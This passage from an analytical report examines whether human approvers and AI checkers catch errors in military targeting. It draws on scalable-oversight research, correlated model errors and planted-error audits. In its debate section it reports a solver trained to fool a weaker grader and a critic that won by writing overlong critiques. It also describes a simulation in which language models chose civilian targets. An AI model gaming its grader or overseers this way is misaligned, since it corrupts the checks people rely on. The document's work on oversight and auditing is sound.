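In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant or people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that people may have done better on factual questions by trusting themselves when they knew the answer and copying the assistant when they didn't. That strategy would not help an approver who knows nothing about the building.

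Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from a model that answered three in four correctly. People using the model were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Reading arguments for both answers first did not help overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. An approver might want that protection even if it also meant doubting some sound nominations, since a mistaken strike often does more harm than a delayed one. In a second study, people who did online research became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

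In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its claims as testimony instead of checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, which would suit a targeting cell with little time.

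*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific subjects, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, which is still not far above a coin toss, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

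The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance. A command that replaced its human judge with a model to save time would therefore need to test that particular model.

Training can also teach a critic to exploit the biases of whoever judges it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems that a weaker model graded. Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted. Training a critic alongside it kept the grader accurate for much longer. But in early runs the critic learned to win by writing very long critiques, which the grader favoured, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. A targeting critic could go wrong similarly if its developers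 rewarded it for objections that officers accept rather than objections that prove correct.

Oversight also gets harder as the system being checked becomes more capable relative to its checker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that with a gap of that size in general ability, oversight would succeed about half the time in debate and roughly one time in ten in three other games, one of which involved finding malicious code. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. The games are too unlike targeting for the figures to carry over, but a command that upgrades the software making nominations should still retest its checkers, because their old catch rate may no longer apply.

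### Which of the assumptions hold for target approval

These methods assume that the judge can check the evidence, which is possible for many claims about places but few about people. In the science-fiction experiment, software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. A targeting critic can offer something similar for a building by showing two dated pictures or a public listing. It can offer much less when the dispute is about who carries a phone, or when the recording is in a compartment that the approver can't access.

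They also depend on having enough time. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study spent about seven minutes on each question, and at that pace checking the six claims about the house would take about 42 minutes. An approver could easily spend that long on a fixed building on a planned list, but not on a launcher about to fire. Forty-two minutes is also about 126 times the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reported spending on each person Lavender had marked.

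The assumption that fails most often is that feedback will come later. Every experiment above had an answer key, which let the researchers see whether the critic had helped and, in some cases, train a better critic. Target approval seldom has an answer key, because the truth about a target often stays unknown after a strike.

The judge has to be free to abstain. In most of the experiments, people had to choose between two answers, but an approver should often say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Carro and colleagues calculated what happens if judges may do this. Across their debate and discussion groups, 61 per cent of all judgments after a debate were right. Among the 28 per cent of judgments in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right. An approver who decided only at that level of confidence would send back nearly three nominations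 in four and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest.

Approvers' formal power to refuse a nomination may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to override a system without harming their careers, form a view before they see its recommendation, and record their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's process for buying software, using an imaginary targeting AI as a test case. It found no fixed step at which anyone must verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before the project moves from planning to execution.

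### What no critic can reveal

All these methods bring out information that one of the parties already has. The debaters in the science-fiction experiment could help because the answer was in the story. If a family moved into the ground floor of a house last week and no sensor or person recorded it, two debaters arguing about the house have no record of the family to point to.

Let R be everything on record about the house, and let C be a critique that a model wrote from R alone. For a reviewer who has already taken in all of R:

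P(family present, given R and C) = P(family present, given R)

The critic would have written the same comment whether or not the family was there, so the comment can't help the reviewer tell whether it was. The comment may still contain general information the reviewer doesn't have, for example that displaced families in the area usually shelter in ground-floor rooms. That should raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a family is in any such house, but it isn't evidence about this one in particular.

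A debate could make matters worse. The model arguing that the house is empty can cite a drone search that found nobody, while the model arguing that it is occupied has nothing to cite. A judge who rewards evidence may side with the first, although the drone could not see indoors. A critic can help most by pointing out that the only search took place by day, two days ago, and asking for another flight or a call to someone in the town. Any new information about the family would have to come from that flight or call.

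### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker also fails when it trusts the same bad record as the system it is checking. Suppose that a system's nominations are wrong 10 per cent of the time and that a checker misses 20 per cent of the errors. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the share of all nominations that are wrong and still get through is:

10% × 20% = 2%

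Now suppose that half the errors come from a database that the checker also trusts, so it misses every one of those. It still catches 80 per cent of the others:

5% + (5% × 20%) = 6%

The table gives the results for 1,000 nominations. The last row assumes that the two checkers miss the remaining errors independently.

| Arrangement | Wrong nominations that get through |
|---|---|
| No checker | 100 |
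| One checker, no shared errors | 20 |
| One checker, half the errors from a shared database | 60 |
| Two checkers, both trusting that database | 52 |

The checker's catch rate has fallen from 80 per cent to 40, but a test that included only faulty reasoning, and no faulty database, would still give 80. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the share of missed errors below 50 per cent. Giving one checker a separate source, such as recent pictures or a public map, could bring it close to 20. In Minab, any checker that looked up the school in the authoritative database would have found the military label and confirmed it.

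Models can also share mistakes without sharing a database, because their developers train them in similar ways on similar material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

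Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

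Measuring models in pairs can still understate how often all of them fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. That share was more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted, though it came from only 17 problems.

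Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For a nomination, one dissenting model with a specific reason should therefore prompt a closer look, even if the other 14 agree. By contrast, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds its method on a judge who nearly always accepts an answer that two advisers share. This saves effort, but the judge will rarely catch a mistake that both advisers make.

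All four studies of shared errors used written questions, but a model reading satellite pictures may fail on different cases from one reading transcripts. Mixing models can also help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58 to 64 per cent, but did not improve the accuracy of panels of copies of one model.

### The case for AI checkers and the main objection

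Many useful checks don't require a very capable system. Software can look up a target's coordinates in public maps and business listings, check them against the no-strike list, and compare old and new pictures. It can repeat this every night for every target, checking the last as thoroughly as the first. Lange lists freedom from fatigue among the attractions of narrow AI systems. The AI agents in the Swiss identification experiment cost $2.24 per person. At that price, a search for each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran would have cost about $29,000, a small fraction of the price of one Tomahawk missile. Analysts would have needed more than 5,400 hours, at the 25 minutes per target assumed earlier for searching databases and maps.

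The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, objects that overseeing AI with more AI raises "the same questions one level up". She is writing about language-model agents that fuse battlefield data and choose what a commander sees, and she compares them to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out the alibi. The prosecutor acts in good faith, but the officer has in effect decided the case. An AI checker that selects which doubts to mention could in effect make the commander's decision in the same way.

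The choice of AI checker may also bring in values nobody discussed. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which language models chose the targets. LLaMA-3.1 picked an average of 3.5 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 picked 0.9. Newer models have replaced both, and choosing targets in a game is different from checking real ones. But if a command asks a model whether the expected harm is acceptable, changing the model could change the answer.

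Defenders of AI checking can reply that Davidovic's regress stops wherever a person can check the AI's finding directly. If the checker reports that a public map shows a school at these coordinates, the reviewer can open the map and look at a new picture of the site, and nobody needs to understand the model or how it found the listing. This answers the objection for alarms but not for clearances, because a report of "no problems found" gives the reviewer no specific finding to check. A command could therefore let an AI checker delay a nomination but never count its approval as evidence in favour. The drawback is that analysts would spend time on false alarms.

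Davidovic's side can still reasonably answer that busy people will treat the absence of a warning as clearance, whatever the rule says. Some Maven users reportedly expected the software to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike, and the anomaly flags that Palantir has since added could strengthen that expectation. Davidovic's own recommendation to build in some controls that no language model interprets would help. An automatic stop on stale records would be one such control, since anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. It would have stopped the nomination of the school in Minab without identifying the building, provided that the record included the date of the observation.

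## Testing whether approval catches errors

Reviewers may approve whatever reaches them even if their command has dated records, an AI checker and an automatic stop. An inspector, legislator or investigator who wants to know whether this happened will usually start with the approver's signature, the software's log and the share of nominations that reviewers rejected, which are all easy to get but prove little.

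To test whether approval catches errors, an inspector needs to know what share of the wrong nominations reviewers stop. This applies the standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, which calls oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe, for instance because people notice when the system has gone wrong and decide whether to override it. Signatures and logs are weaker evidence, since an officer who kept a folder open for 11 minutes before signing may not have spent that time reviewing it. Even close attention may not be enough, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people can't reliably catch an AI system's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

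### What a low rejection rate can mean

Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 nominations. Very different reviews could produce that 2 per cent:

| Wrong nominations among the 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

The reviewers in the top row are perfect, but those in the bottom row could have got their result by rejecting every fiftieth nomination without reading it. A high rejection rate isn't good evidence that reviewers catch errors either, because the nominations may be terrible or the reviewers may be sending them back over missing forms. A command that knows inspectors look at the rate can raise it by returning a few nominations for spelling mistakes.

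The reasons for rejections are more informative than the number of rejections. An inspector should also look at approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

### Planting errors in exercises

Testers can measure the catch rate directly by putting known errors into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 40, the catch rate is 30 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 real nominations are wrong and reviewers do equally well on those, the number that pass is:

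50 × (1 − 12/40) = 35

With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47 per cent, so between about 27 and 42 of the 50 real errors would pass. The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the 12 catches were 11 of 20 wrong coordinates and 1 of 20 outdated labels. If 40 of the 50 real errors are outdated labels, reviewers will catch only seven or eight, and more than 42 will pass. The exercise also needs sound nominations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 40 planted errors.

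*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to build such cases, developed for checking AI judgment in science. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy, and introduces one known change. For targeting, the tester could take a thoroughly checked folder for a depot and move its coordinates 300 metres. The tester then gives some reviewers neutral instructions and explicitly tells others to audit the material. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 errors with neutral instructions and 32 of 40 when told to audit, they have the evidence and skill to find the errors but normally aren't looking for them. If they catch only 13 when told to audit, they probably lack the evidence, time or training, and telling them to be careful won't help.

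Airports have tested human checkers with planted threats for years. In the United States, undercover testers try to carry mock weapons and explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. In 2015 screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 tests, according to an ABC News report cited in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). Two years later an ABC source put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent (Fortune, 2017). The official results are classified, so both figures come from leaks. But the inspector general whose office ran the tests said publicly that investigators had found layers of security "simply missing" in a round at eight airports. He blamed technology and procedures as well as human error (The Washington Times, 2015).

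The airport tests also show how easily local staff can spoil a test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared results from the same scenarios run by airport staff and by headquarters staff. In three successive six-month periods, screeners appeared to do better when their own airport tested them. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the official in charge of the tests standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised a test because the airport always used the same bag. In an earlier case, a message on a TSA network described the undercover testers, including the fact that they travelled as a couple. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never warned the inspector general that the test was compromised, according to Defense Daily.

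A targeting inspector can copy the precautions of the TSA office whose methods GAO praised. Because word spreads quickly, its testers didn't tell the airport's security director until just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round. They also discarded results from screeners who had seen the same item before.

Planted errors can be unrealistically hard to catch. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the agency's testers were "super terrorists" who knew the protocols and could hide things better than any real terrorist, according to Good Morning America. Nobody deliberately hides the error in an outdated target record, so the fairest planted errors are copies of mistakes that reviewers have missed, such as the street-number error in Belgrade or a phone that its owner has sold.

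Safety is the hardest limit to get around. A false nomination on a live strike list could kill people, so testers have to use a separate copy of the system, and reviewers will often realise they are in an exercise. Some may take less care because nobody can die, but most people work harder when they know somebody is watching. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of false nominations in an exercise, they probably catch a smaller share on an ordinary night shift.

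### Re-examining a random sample

An inspector can also draw approved nominations at random and have analysts who had no part in them repeat the full check. If a share p of the approved nominations is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. When p is 5 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent for 60 cases, so an inspector who finds no errors in 60 cases can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5 per cent. For n cases without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

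The table applies it to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, using the two-hour check assumed earlier for buildings.

| Random cases, all clean | Error rate could still be as high as | Wrong targets among 13,000 | Analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | about 650 | 120 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 130 | 600 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 13 | 6,000 |

An inspector who checks a sample of 60 approvals can miss a bad review process. The reviewers in the middle row of the rejection table approved 980 nominations, 35 of them wrong, and a random sample of 60 of those approvals would have about a one in nine chance of including none of the 35.

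These limits assume that the second check finds every error. If it finds only half, 60 clean cases are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. If the analysts consult the same outdated database, they will find almost none of the errors that came from it. Rechecking the Minab record against that database, for example, would have confirmed the military label. The inspector should ask which sources the analysts used that the original reviewers did not. The inspector also has to choose the cases, and should sample houses, vehicles and people separately, since 60 cases from a list of mostly vehicles may include only two or three houses.

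Finding no errors in a sample of approved nominations doesn't show that the reviewers caught any, because the nominations may have been sound before review. To test the reviewers, analysts can check some nominations before the reviewers see them, then compare their findings with the reviewers' decisions. Checking before a strike also lets the analysts examine the target before it is damaged or destroyed. For each case, they should record separately whether the target was what the nomination claimed and whether the evidence justified approval, since a poorly supported guess can turn out to be right.

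### Asking approvers what they relied on

Interviews can show whether an approver engaged with a particular case. The interviewer asks what evidence the decision depended on and what would have changed it. For the house by the mill, an approver might say, "The phone match. I'd have refused if anyone else had scored nearly as high." The commander's brother did score nearly as high, so if his score was in the folder, the approver hadn't seen it or hadn't understood it. An answer like "I'd have refused if it had been a civilian house" only restates the law, so it doesn't show that the approver engaged with the case.

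It is best to question the approver within a day or so, before they learn how the strike turned out, and to compare their answers with the log. An approver who cites a photograph that nobody opened is mistaken or lying. An approver who relied on an analyst can also have a good answer, if the analyst examined the evidence and the approver can name the analyst.

When asked about a past decision, people forget details, tidy up their reasons and protect themselves, especially if the answer could end a career. Their confidence is also a poor guide to whether they checked well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on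 their accuracy.

An experiment can test whether approvers act as they say they do. If they all say they would refuse old evidence, the inspector can give half of them a folder with a picture from last week and the other half the same folder with a six-year-old picture. If both groups approve equally often, the date is not affecting their decisions.

### What battle damage assessment can find

A strike gives the military another chance to discover a mistake. American forces review the results through battle damage assessment, which has three phases. The first is a quick estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it physically damaged. In the second, analysts look in more detail and judge whether the target can still function. In the third, they assess the effect on the larger enemy system, such as the navy that a base belongs to.

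All three phases mainly assess how well the attack worked, so a strike on the wrong target can pass as a success. If the record lists a school as a naval facility, an analyst can truthfully report that the missile hit the intended building and that the "facility" no longer functions. The third phase has the best chance of exposing the error because, according to Cohen, it is a review of all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In Minab, that review could have shown the same analyst the pictures with and without the dividing wall.

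Cohen's sources said in July 2026 that the first two phases had been finished within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had ordered the third phase by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately, and the sources called the omission unprecedented.

A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the two could not run together because the case needed a body independent of every agency involved in the strike. The concern has some basis, since the DIA had supplied the military label and would have been judging its own work. But the DIA had taken part in the earlier phases, and one source said that both reviews could have run at the same time, with the DIA's analysis serving as evidence for the investigators. The need for independence also doesn't explain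 why Central Command reportedly restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers while commanders were still ordering strikes.

The same source offered a less flattering explanation. In 2025 a third-phase assessment by the DIA found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. The White House was furious, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later fired the agency's director. According to the source, senior leaders did not want a repeat. This is one anonymous person's view of their motives, and the official instead presents the omission as a deliberate choice of a more independent review.

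After undercover tests at airports in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security limited access to a key finding to 13 people, excluding the TSA leaders who would have to fix the problem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the inspector general's recommendations were still unresolved the following March. Problems found by a test of target approval could also go unfixed if the results never reach the reviewers.

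*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, proposes a rule that would make serious failures harder to ignore. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The rule resembles the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. An enemy might invent deaths to get a useful system suspended, so the rule would depend heavily on who decides which evidence is credible. It also wouldn't be triggered by deaths that nobody had reported.

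### Deaths that never enter the error record

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with AI is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. What happened also has to be recorded. A death inside a collapsed house may not show on video, the relatives may have fled or died, and survivors may not know which air force to contact. If nobody reports the death, the strike stays in the files as a success.

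The gaps are larger in some places than in others. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes in a city and 1,000 in remote villages, and 40 in each group hit the wrong target. People report 20 of the mistakes in the city, where there are journalists and working phones, and 2 in the villages. The official error rates are 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent, although the true rate is 4 per cent in both places. A commander who trusts these figures will move reviewers from the villages to the city. Software trained on them will learn that nominations in villages are almost always right.

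A strike with no complaint should count as unknown rather than correct until somebody has investigated it. Outside records can fill some of the gaps. Airwars (2026), for example, compiled a list of Minab's dead, partly by rebuilding family trees. It notes that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. An official tally based on admitted harm would have left out at least 157 deaths. Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, which Michigan Public described as dramatic, left fewer people to look for such cases.

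### Records to request and signs of nominal approval

An inspector with the right clearance should ask for the following records, covering ordinary days as well as the day of a known mistake.

| Record | Finding that suggests nominal approval |
|---|---|
| The folder and the screen as the approver saw them, with a log of what the approver opened | The approver had only a conclusion, or never opened the evidence |
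| All nominations, including withdrawn and rejected ones, with reasons | Reviewers rejected only for clerical faults, or pasted the same reason into hundreds of approvals |
| Staff rosters and daily volumes | The hours available allow seconds per case, and no earlier check makes up for it |
| Warnings, objections and what happened to them | Staff cleared warnings without a new observation, or nobody had the power to stop a strike |
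| Planted-error results for each type of error, plus rejections of sound nominations | Reviewers reject wrong and sound nominations at about the same rate |
| Random re-examinations, with the sources used | The command chose the cases, or the analysts used only the original database |
| Interview notes from soon after the decision | Approvers can't name the evidence they relied on or anything that would have changed their minds |
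| Damage assessments, outside casualty reports and later corrections to target records | Confirmed mistakes led to no correction, or reviewers never learned of them |

If the test was large enough, the planted-error result is the most damaging of these findings, because it means that approval adds nothing to the case for a target. Most of the others can have an innocent explanation. For example, an approver who spends 20 seconds on a depot may be relying on a two-hour check from that morning. In that case, the inspector should be able to find the analyst who did the check and ask what they looked at.
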